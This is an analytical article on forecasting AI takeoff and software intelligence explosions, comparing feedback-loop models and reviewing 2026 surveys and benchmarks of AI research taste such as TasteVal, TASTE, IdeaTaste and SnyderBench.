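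The condition m > β is a special case of a more general rule. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw AI progress as a network in which each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops that run from software efficiency back to its own improvement. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is more than 1. In the AI Futures Model, the direct effect of S on its own improvement has an elasticity of 1 − β, and the loop through taste adds m. The total is 1 − β + m, which is more than 1 exactly when m > β.

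They also tried to check whether the condition holds today. On their calibration, it requires a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the speedups that AI engineers report, they put the figure at around 9% since coding agents came out, and they think it has been rising. Those reports are mostly about engineering. If AI taste has little effect until it passes that of most human researchers, as the AI Futures Model implies, a 9% figure today is compatible with a much stronger loop later.

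### Why a run without a singularity can still reach superintelligence

The derivation above leaves out compute growth, which continues in the full model. More training compute directly makes the AI more capable, which improves its taste, and more experiment compute raises throughput.

Suppose m and β take their median values, the company already has all the coders it can use, and software efficiency doubles four times in a year. With fixed compute, progress would be about 17% slower at the end of the year than at the start. If the company also doubles its compute, the extra training compute raises taste by 19% and the extra experiment compute raises throughput by 57%, so progress ends the year roughly 55% faster than it began. In this example, compute needs to grow by about 23% a year to keep the pace steady.

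In the median run, improvements in taste are almost enough to sustain acceleration, so small contributions from other sources make a large difference. With Lifland's original parameters, the median run took five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, even though taste alone would not have kept it accelerating. Further automation of coding also contributes. In other runs the intelligence explosion fades, and superintelligence is delayed until more chips are available.

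The *AI 2027* takeoff model held compute constant, so AI progress in each run either accelerated sharply or stalled. The newer model gives less weight to both extremes. It may still overestimate the chance of a slow takeoff, because it leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, chip manufacturing or the wider economy that pays for them.

### Counting better AI as more workers

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden model the same feedback loop without a variable for taste. Their simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher with thirty equally capable copies, each thinking thirty times as fast. They estimate that these copies initially make software progress about 8 times faster, with a range of 2 to 32. The simulation holds compute constant throughout.

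Whether progress then speeds up depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of the software produces more than enough AI labour for the next one. An earlier paper from Forethought used the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort and found that AI software was probably improving faster than effort was growing.

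Davidson and Houlden measure software in parallel workers. An improvement that lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips is one doubling. If an improvement makes each copy smarter instead, they ask how many extra copies would have been equally useful. They start from historical data and make a series of adjustments:

| Consideration | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Efficiency gains in computer vision per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
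| More efficient training also produces smarter AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add to the gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware with easy improvements to find | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around this median, spread evenly on a log scale, which puts about 58% of the probability above 1. The second step, estimating how many extra copies a smarter AI is worth, matters most for the comparison with taste. Small machine learning experiments suggested multiplying r by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Without that factor, the same adjustments give an r of about 0.6 and progress slows down, so their median case for acceleration depends on this rough estimate.

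Their formula for how the pace changes resembles the one for taste:

time for next doubling of software ÷ time for last one = 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. Its median is 0.3, which allows for duplicated work and for the share of progress that comes from compute. At the median r of 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Davidson and Houlden also make r fall as software approaches its physical limits, which they estimate are 6 to 16 years of progress away at recent rates. With the median values, r drops below 1 after seven or eight doublings, when progress is only about 16% faster than at the start. Most of the speed in their median case therefore comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop matters mainly when r is high. They give a 60% chance that more than three years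 of AI progress will happen in under a year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress will.

The AI Futures Project's modellers used taste instead because they expect better taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion and wanted to estimate it directly. They also consider the quality of research taste a much more natural unit than parallel workers.

The two approaches can still be compared, because m/β plays the same role as r and doesn't depend on the units used for software. The original median for m/β is 0.79, against Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. Each figure is well within the other estimate's uncertainty, so they disagree less than their falling on opposite sides of 1 suggests. Davidson and Houlden's estimate starts from a measured trend. Taste is closer to what matters, but it has no comparable historical record, so the modellers had to estimate m from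 surveys and from how quickly AI has moved through the human range at other skills.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects more strongly to counting workers. Such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli includes the AI Futures Project's work in this criticism. The criticism applies only in part, because in that project's model more experiments can make up for poor taste, though limited compute makes this increasingly difficult.

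He replaces the single measure with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. He finds that a software intelligence explosion needs returns greater than 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of them.

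This seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project's view that taste will drive takeoff. Whether it does depends on how much compute good judgement requires. In the AI Futures Model, taste depends only on how capable the AI is, so a company gets the full benefit without setting aside any chips for it. That is reasonable if deciding what to run takes little compute compared with running it. But if AI gets its taste from long deliberation over thousands of candidate experiments, the number of copies a company can run becomes important again, and Tadepalli's efficiency condition could limit taste as well. Tadepalli's model also has a large gap. It includes compute for running AI researchers but none for experiments, so it can't show how a shortage of experiment compute would slow progress.

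### Limits to working in parallel

In all these models, adding researchers always helps, though returns diminish at a constant rate. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, for example, thirty times as many AI researchers make software progress 2.8 times faster, whether the company starts with a thousand researchers or a billion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because people have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over.

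Trammell proposes that the useful amount of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", which divides up and recombines their work. One of his examples is software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The effect of automation then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it falls behind them but still improves faster than technology in general, an explosion happens more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

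Historical data can't be used to tell which case applies, because a shortage of researchers was probably the tighter limit in the past. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a set time. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

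This argument is a bigger problem for Davidson and Houlden than for the AI Futures Model, in which extra coders soon stop adding much and the main feedback loop runs through taste. Trammell lists better research taste as a way for automation to speed up research without more researchers, but the causes he gives for the limit also affect taste.

One reason is that experiments contain steps that have to happen in order. Better taste can reduce the number of experiments a discovery needs, but researchers still have to wait for the first result before choosing the second experiment. In the AI Futures Model, tenfold better taste means tenfold progress, however long each experiment takes. Kokotajlo has said he wants to think more about such serial bottlenecks, since the model assumes that experiment compute will be in short supply instead.

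The other reason is coordination. AI copies can share code and results easily, and Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this, but copies of the same AI also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If every copy has the same excellent taste, they may all overlook the same promising direction. A company that replaces a varied group of researchers with copies of one AI could therefore lose a range of judgment that an average taste score doesn't measure. Trammell thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

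### Retraining

The equations also assume that a company benefits from a discovery immediately. As soon as S rises, effective compute rises and the AI's taste improves. In reality, a more efficient training method doesn't improve an AI that has already finished training, so the company has to train a new one to benefit.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson, examines how much retraining slows the acceleration of AI progress. He estimates very roughly that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For AI progress as a whole to go twice as fast, training runs also have to take half as long. A company can shorten them this much with one more doubling of efficiency, by training an equally good AI on half the compute instead of a better AI on the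 same compute. It then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very aggressive case where one doubling would otherwise be enough, the company needs two, so retraining makes the most difference in the most extreme scenarios.

Retraining can slow progress but can't stop it from accelerating, as long as the company can keep shortening its training runs. Shorter runs require spreading each run over more chips at once, and if that proves difficult, the delay could be much longer.

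Davidson also built a simple simulation in which AI takes over research while training runs are still long. The company divides its compute equally between research and continuous retraining. The table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite in the simulation. (In reality some other limit would come first.)

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
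|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining doubles or triples the time, instead of adding 20% as in the earlier estimate. That estimate was based on companies gradually shortening their training runs as research sped up, but in the simulation full automation arrives while a run still takes one to three months. The size of the delay therefore depends on how suddenly AI takes over the research. The simulation leaves out improvements that companies can make to an existing AI without retraining it from scratch, such as better prompts, tools or fine-tuning. If an AI can learn research taste from the results it reads while working, some of the improvement in taste won't have to wait for the next training run either.

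Davidson and Houlden later added retraining to their model, and it changed their main probabilities by no more than two percentage points. One reason is that their median values imply a much slower acceleration than the earlier note did. It takes about twenty software doublings to double the pace, so one more makes little difference.

The AI Futures Project left retraining out of its model until August 2026, when it began simulating the leading AI's training run. Software improvements now make the AI more capable only after it has been trained with them. With both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's parameters, this change made takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast takeoff less likely. It also lets the modellers estimate how much a policy restricting compute would slow AI development.

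## Estimating taste from surveys and judgement

The AI Futures Model needs three numbers for taste: the ratio of a top researcher's taste to a median researcher's, the taste of an AI that has just become an Automated Coder, and the rate at which AI taste improves. The modellers based the ratio on small surveys, chose the starting taste by judgement, and inferred the rate from how quickly AI has improved at other skills.

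### Asking researchers about their colleagues

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a company made up of its best people would progress 4 times as fast as one made up of its median people. They then surveyed eight friends from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the takeoff forecast between November 2024 and March 2025. The median answer was 6.25x, or 3.25x for research taste alone. If taste and engineering multiply, engineering accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9, so these respondents thought the best people differ from the median more in taste than in engineering.

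The forecast also required an estimate of the gain from replacing a company's actual staff, some of whom are already excellent, with copies of its best person. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed this would be half of the full gain on a multiplicative scale, or 2.5x, with a 90% range of 1.25x to 5x. The equivalent range for the full gain would be about 1.6x to 25x.

Some of the uncertainty comes from how respondents interpreted the word "best". The best of 1,000 researchers is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, but the best of 100 is only about 2.3. If respondents had the best of 100 in mind when they answered 3.25x, then on the model's lognormal scale a one-in-1,000 researcher would have a taste of about 4.8x, which is a bigger difference than any revision the modellers made in 2026.

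The definition of the top also matters for the later survey of twelve people, which Lifland used to check that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount. For example, if a one-in-1,000 researcher has 3.7 times the median taste, someone at the 90th percentile should have about 1.7 times. If the multiplier is constant, the ratio of the gain per standard deviation above the 90th percentile to the gain per standard deviation above the median should be 1. The ratio was 1.01 when the top was defined as one in 1,000 and 0.95 when it was defined as one in 100.

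It is odd that the ratio fell when the top was defined as one in 100. That definition moves the top much closer to the 90th percentile, so the same gain happens over a shorter distance, and the ratio should rise by about 30% if the answers stay the same. Lifland may have used a further step that explains this, or one of the two figures may be wrong. Either way, the survey supports a constant gain less strongly than two figures so close to 1 suggest.

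### What a dozen answers can support

Suppose that the typical answer among researchers at leading companies is 3.7x, and that two-thirds of them would answer within a factor of two of it. The median answer from twelve of them chosen at random would fall between about 2.3x and 6x in 95% of cases. With Lifland's original slope, those two values mean that taste doubles 0.16 and 0.34 times, respectively, for each doubling of effective compute. The threshold for a taste-only singularity is 0.315, so sampling error alone could put the forecast on either side of it.

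Real answers may vary more than this. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an earlier survey in which five current or former employees of frontier AI companies imagined having thirty AI copies of each colleague, all working thirty times as fast. The respondents' estimates of the speedup in AI progress ranged from 1.5x to 20x, with an average of about 5x. They also estimated the speedup from separate causes, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs. Those estimates multiplied together to about 14x, nearly three times the average they gave when asked directly.

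A larger survey would reduce the sampling error but not any bias the respondents share. Eight friends of two forecasters are not a random sample of AI researchers, and people who know each other may have heard the same stories about the same exceptional colleagues. A dozen answers are probably enough to reject the idea that top researchers are barely better than median ones, but too few to distinguish a ratio of 3.7x from one of 4.35x.

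### Whether researchers can judge taste

Even a large survey would only collect opinions about research taste, which researchers rarely get to observe directly. Judging a colleague's choice of experiment requires knowing what the rejected experiments would have found, and usually nobody runs those. Companies also tend to give their most respected researchers more compute and stronger teams, which makes those researchers' choices look better than they were.

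Luck also makes taste harder to judge. Suppose 100 researchers have identical taste and each chooses ten experiments, whose values follow a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 1. The luckiest researcher's experiments would typically be worth more than 2.5 times as much as the median researcher's. Colleagues who judged by results would therefore see most of a 3.25x gap in taste, even though everyone's taste was the same. If each researcher chose 100 experiments, the gap would be only about 1.4x, but few people choose that many major experiments while the same colleagues are there to observe them.

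Researchers might also underestimate the gap. If the best person in a team talks the others out of bad experiments, the others' records improve and the gap looks smaller than it is. It's hard to say which error is larger.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also drew on conversations with researchers and on the very high pay that AI companies offer their top people. Pay is useful evidence because the companies are risking their own money, but it also reflects engineering skill, leadership and the value of keeping someone away from a competitor, not just taste.

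A better survey would ask about particular decisions. Researchers could rank a set of proposals, and the company could then carry out all of them. This would be expensive, but it would measure how much better the top researchers' choices are without relying on their reputations.

### The rate of improvement

The slope in the taste equation is the rate at which AI taste improves, measured in standard deviations of human taste per year of AI progress at roughly the recent pace. Kwa's summary describes it as a gain per doubling of effective compute, but that is inconsistent with the published numbers. A gain of 2.1 standard deviations per doubling would make taste more than double each time effective compute doubled, whereas in the model's median case taste goes through only about a quarter of a doubling.

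That median implies that 2.1 standard deviations correspond to about a 36-fold increase in effective compute, which is close to the modellers' estimate of a year's progress. They estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 had about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier, or about a 45-fold increase a year. Once AI speeds up research, a "year" of progress takes less than a calendar year.

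The modellers estimated the slope from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. For a given skill, a forecaster finds when AI matched a median practitioner and when it matched one of the best, then divides the gap between them, in standard deviations, by the time AI took to cross it. For instance, if AI took 18 months to get from the median professional to the best of 1,000, it covered 3.1 standard deviations, or about 2.1 a year. The modellers think this method is the main reason the AI Futures Model gives a slower takeoff than the model for *AI 2027*, which implied faster improvement in taste.

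The answer depends a lot on which skill the forecaster picks. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI progress, found that Go programs took more than thirty years to go from human beginner level to beating the best players in 2017. Progress was much faster on technical and scientific benchmarks. According to *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, AI passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025, and should reach top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

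Part of the difference is that a Go beginner is much further from a champion than a median AI researcher is from a top one. Compute also grew more slowly for most of those thirty years, so there was less progress per year. The step from domain experts to top performers is a fairer comparison for the taste slope. If a domain expert is the median professional and a top performer is the best of 1,000, the benchmark dates imply a slope of about 1.1 to 1.7, which is lower than any of the AI Futures modellers' estimates. But the benchmark forecast relies on sparse data about human performance, and "top performer" may not mean one in 1,000.

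The analogy assumes that taste will improve about as fast as the skills used for comparison. Most of those skills have clear scores, which let people tell when AI crossed the human range but also make a skill easier to train. The sample also leaves out skills on which AI hasn't yet caught up with humans, unless the forecaster allows for them. Both problems probably make the estimated slope too high. But AI companies will have a strong reason to train for taste once coding stops being the main constraint, and past trends don't reflect that future effort.

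Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a separate guess of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, with "huge error bars". In the same units, Lifland's original slope is about 1.35 and Kokotajlo's is about 1.9. However, Redwood Research measures against everyone in a profession, while the AI Futures scale uses staff at a leading AI company. Those staff probably differ less from each other, so the same improvement would cover more standard deviations on the AI Futures scale. Redwood Research's guess also assumes that some of the extra compute goes into running more and faster copies. Adjusting for both differences would bring the guess closer to the modellers' values, but it is also a judgement rather than a measurement.

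### The taste of an Automated Coder

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the first superhuman coder would have the research taste of someone at the 25th percentile of a company's researchers. They estimated how long humans alone would need to close the gap to the best researcher by listing possible reasons for it:

| Why the superhuman coder falls short | Probability | Time for humans to close the gap |
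|---|---|---|
| It doesn't, or hardly does | 15% | none |
| It needs new training exercises, but no more compute | 25% | 2 years |
| It needs new exercises and more compute | 30% | about 5 years |
| Researchers must first solve a scientific problem, such as learning from less data | 30% | about 5 years |

The table makes their reasoning easy to challenge, since someone who thinks AI already learns efficiently enough can cut the last row and see what changes. The probabilities are guesses. They argued that the scientific problem would take years rather than decades to solve because game-playing AI had overcome many similar obstacles in about ten years.

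In the current model with Lifland's original slope, starting at the median research taste instead of the 25th percentile saves only about four months of progress at the recent pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that salaries differ much less below the median than above it, probably because companies don't hire people under a certain standard. A researcher at the 25th percentile might therefore be only slightly worse than the median, instead of having the 0.75x taste that the lognormal scale gives.

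### The August 2026 revisions

The revisions in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* came after early results from TasteVal, a test P-Zero Research had not yet published, persuaded Lifland that AI taste was improving faster than he had thought. The last two columns below show what each forecaster's slope and ratio imply. A year of progress means the same 36-fold increase in effective compute throughout.

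| Forecaster | Top-to-median ratio | Slope | Progress needed to go from median to top | Growth in taste per year of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before | 3.7x | 2.1 | 18 months | 2.4x |
| Lifland, after | 4x | 2.3 | 16 months | 2.8x |
| Halstead | 4.35x | 2.69 | 14 months | 3.6x |
| Kokotajlo, unchanged | 4x | 3 | 12 months | 3.8x |

Kokotajlo kept his slope because it was already higher than the other two. That is a reason not to raise it, but evidence that moves an estimate from 2.1 to 2.3 doesn't show that 3 is right, and might count slightly against it. The three estimates are close together but not independent, because the forecasters work on the same model and at least two of them adjusted to the same test.

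The change to Lifland's ratio is harder to explain than the change to his slope. If newer AIs do better on a taste test, AI taste is probably improving faster, but this doesn't show that the best human researchers are further ahead of median ones. For that, the test results would also have to show a wider spread among people.

The results seem most relevant to the starting taste, which Lifland did not change. Halstead reported that an existing model, Claude Opus 5, already matched human experts on the test's tasks. If that carries over to real research, an AI could have at least median taste before anyone builds an Automated Coder, and the 25th percentile would be too low a starting value.

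A different kind of evidence pointed the same way in November. Lifland and colleagues selected the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. In the median selected run, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. This method avoids asking people about taste, but it relies on the model's equations being right. If research sped up for a reason the model leaves out, the method would attribute some of that speedup to taste. Lifland and colleagues were unsure why their earlier forecasts had been too slow, and they were considering changing the equations as well as the parameters.

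## Tests of research taste in AI systems

Researchers can test research taste by giving AIs and human experts the same problem and resources and comparing how far each gets, instead of asking people how good someone's taste is. Several groups published tests of research taste in 2026, and their results look contradictory, largely because each test covers a different skill within "taste". In one test, the best AI makes progress more than twice as fast as the best human experts. In others, AIs do little better than guessing, or they write papers that experts reject.

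### Running experiments on a fixed problem

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) describe the P-Zero Research test, whose early results had already led Lifland to raise his estimates. They divide research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but leave out the first. They credit a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing time on the same hardware with twice the expert's taste, or a compute multiplier of 2x.

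The eight tasks resemble work at AI companies, such as selecting training data, training a small language model or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote them from scratch and keep them private so that no AI can have seen a solution. They published one unused task as an example, in which the researcher selects 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The score depends on how well a small model trained on the selection predicts unseen text.

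The AI under test describes experiments in words instead of writing code. A second AI, the Coder, implements each experiment and reports the results without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, whether the researcher is a human or an AI. A monitoring AI rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Researchers see their scores on one set of data, but their final result comes from another set that they never see. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

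For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and defined the best human attempt at each task as 1x. They then ran 20 AIs released between 2023 and 2026 six times on each task. The table shows some of the results.

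| AI | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03x | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28x | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84x | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29x | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60x | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30x | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Among AIs in the standard setup, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1x. The intervals are wide because an AI's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks, and there are only eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. They find that the multiplier of the leading AIs doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months.

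The best of several experts is a higher baseline than the median researcher used in the AI Futures Model. Each task had three experts on average, and on that model's original scale, the best of three random researchers would typically have about 1.4 times the median taste. This would put Opus 5.5 at about 3.3x, close to the 3.7x to 4.35x that the modellers assign to a top researcher, though the interval would run from 1.6x to 6.2x. The comparison also assumes that the experts resemble the staff of a leading AI company.

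Opus 5.5 is also much cheaper, averaging about $280 per attempt, including the chip and all the helper AIs, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. A company could therefore run about thirty AI attempts for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best.

### Why speed and final scores give different trends

Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how good each final result was, regardless of how quickly the AI produced it. They used a scale on which a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's solution scores 1. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration.

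The two measures diverge because improvements get harder to find during an attempt. Suppose an expert's score rises by 10 points each time the computing time doubles, from 80 points after 10 hours to 90 after 20 and 100 after 40. In the same 40 hours, someone who works twice as fast would reach 110 points, and someone four times as fast would reach 120. Each doubling of speed adds the same 10 points, so exponential growth in taste produces only slow, steady growth in scores.

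The results in the table fit this explanation. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released 30 months apart, the compute multiplier rose about 9-fold and the final score about 3-fold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, released less than a year apart, the multiplier rose another 8-fold but the final score only 1.6-fold. Near the experts' level, a small gain in score therefore corresponds to a much larger saving of compute than it does at lower scores.

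The scoring rule probably exaggerates this effect. To compare two attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of the weaker one and find when the stronger one first reached it, but they count the weaker attempt as taking all 40 hours. Suppose an expert and an AI both stop improving after ten hours. If the AI finishes 1% below the expert, it gets a multiplier of 0.25x, and if it finishes 1% above, it gets 4x. Averaging over many attempts smooths out these jumps, as does comparing each AI with the closest of three reference points. The trend also changes little under most of the alternative methods they tried. It slows when they cut the attempts short, as expected if flat curves late in an attempt account for some of the acceleration, but it stays within the published interval for any budget of ten hours or more.

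A forecast still needs the compute multiplier, because a final score mixes taste with diminishing returns, which the AI Futures Model represents with a separate parameter, β. A forecaster who used the score as a measure of taste would count diminishing returns twice. It also matters that the compute is serial, meaning that the chip runs one experiment after another. The model assumes that doubling the number of chips less than doubles throughput, but a researcher who finishes in half the time on the same chip is working at twice the speed.

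The final score helps show whether an AI finds improvements that experts would never find. The compute multiplier doesn't measure this, because once an AI passes the reference score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it got there.

### How far the TasteVal result extends

A clear score makes research easier. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the AI that a hidden score existed but not how they calculated it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. The experts had the scoring rule, so a fair comparison would put the AIs somewhat higher. Both multipliers fell by a little over half, which suggests that messier problems lower the level of AI taste without slowing its growth. However, with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.

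The AIs were also worse than the best experts at telling real improvements from noise. Those experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any later gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea partway through.

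Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the solutions that AIs submitted, and it found none with a structurally new component. It found none among the experts' solutions either, 72% of which combined published methods without changing them. The absence of new components is therefore not evidence that AIs are behind experts. It may mean that forty hours on one chip rewards competent recombination, in which case TasteVal provides little evidence about the rarer kind of taste that leads to new methods.

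Thinking for longer improves the choice of experiments. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58x at low reasoning effort, 0.97x at medium and 1.29x at the maximum. When Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking between experiments, its efficiency rose by a further factor of about 1.4, though the interval for that gain includes no improvement. If these results carry over to larger projects, taste requires compute that the AI Futures Model leaves out, and a company would have to divide its compute between choosing experiments and running them.

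AIs have improved far more slowly at a related skill, predicting the results of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked AIs to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best AIs have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, AIs would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030. A researcher who predicts results well can skip many experiments, so either small gains in prediction save a lot of compute or the AIs are getting better at something else, such as making fuller use of each result.

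### Choosing between proposals

Researchers choose what to study by comparing projects that nobody has carried out, so there is no score to check their choices against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used experts' preferences as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

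Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. From the transcripts, Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal.

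For the final test, they kept 92 pairs in which a researcher who was strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these choices. Claude Fable 5, the best-performing AI, agreed with 60%, and the other AIs' results were within the range that guessing would produce. With so few pairs, each AI's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

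Some of the gap comes from AIs giving too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its research question, although their instructions said not to. This bias may be easy to correct. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as the overall 60%, Fable 5 did much worse than chance on the other 18 pairs.

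The 77% also overstates how well researchers judge proposals in general, because it covers only cases where somebody found the choice clear. Agreement of 53% implies a correlation of about 0.1 between two researchers' scores. If each score is the proposal's true quality plus an independent error, each researcher's scores have a correlation of about 0.3 with true quality. In Lifland's experiment pool, a team with judgement that accurate, choosing from sixteen candidates, would do about 1.7 times better than a random pick, compared with 5.8 times for a team with perfect judgement. This probably underestimates researchers, since the proposals had already been filtered several times and may have been hard to tell apart. But it is a reason to doubt that agreement with experts is a good substitute for knowing which projects succeed.

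### Questions and methods

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI proposals with the research that people went on to do. They gave six AIs the literature on four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They checked how often these shared a problem, motivation, method or research plan with papers published between January and August 2026. Human papers don't often share ideas with one another, so they used the rate at which the 2026 papers matched each other as the human level. The AI proposals reached about 26% of this level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas.

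The proposals shared research problems with human papers far more often than they shared methods. Zhong and colleagues conclude that AIs find the right directions but have trouble turning them into concrete approaches. Their evidence is mixed, because human papers follow the same pattern. Among the 2026 papers in machine learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another paper and only 4% shared a method. Relative to the human rates, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse on methods than on problems, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached about a third of the human rate on both.

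Matching human papers was also a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, yet its proposals got the lowest ratings when eleven reviewers scored 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The reviewers gave AI proposals an average overall score of 39 out of 100 and human papers 49. The gap was 4 points for presentation but 20 for expected success. It was wider still for proposals unlike any human paper, so most of these were probably weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

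Those ratings may be a little unfair to the AIs. Authors usually publish ideas that worked, while nobody had tried the AIs' proposals. In 86% of their reviews, the reviewers also correctly guessed that an AI had written the proposal. The six AIs were mostly small or cheap models, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best ones would do.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers tested stronger models in political science and found the opposite weakness. For their test, SnyderBench, they had 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AIs then compared each proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited paper by the political scientist Jim Snyder, without knowing the source of either.

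The graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, nearly all new frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic won the comparison, largely because they had learned to look for natural experiments, in which events happen to separate similar groups. Most of the new models still lost on the importance of their questions, but the human graders disagreed with each other about which questions were important. Hall and Myers suggest that AIs may lack a real skill, or that the quality of a question in this field may be too poorly defined for anyone to be better at choosing questions.

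Some of the AIs' advantage in design may come from progress in the field, because many of Snyder's papers were decades old. The models had also read summaries of 22 of his papers as examples of good taste. Differences in scoring help explain the contrast with IdeaTaste. Zhong and colleagues count an unusual method as a miss even if it would work, whereas a SnyderBench grader can prefer it to the original. Forecasters can't conclude from these two tests that AI is generally better at either questions or methods.

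### Carrying out a whole project

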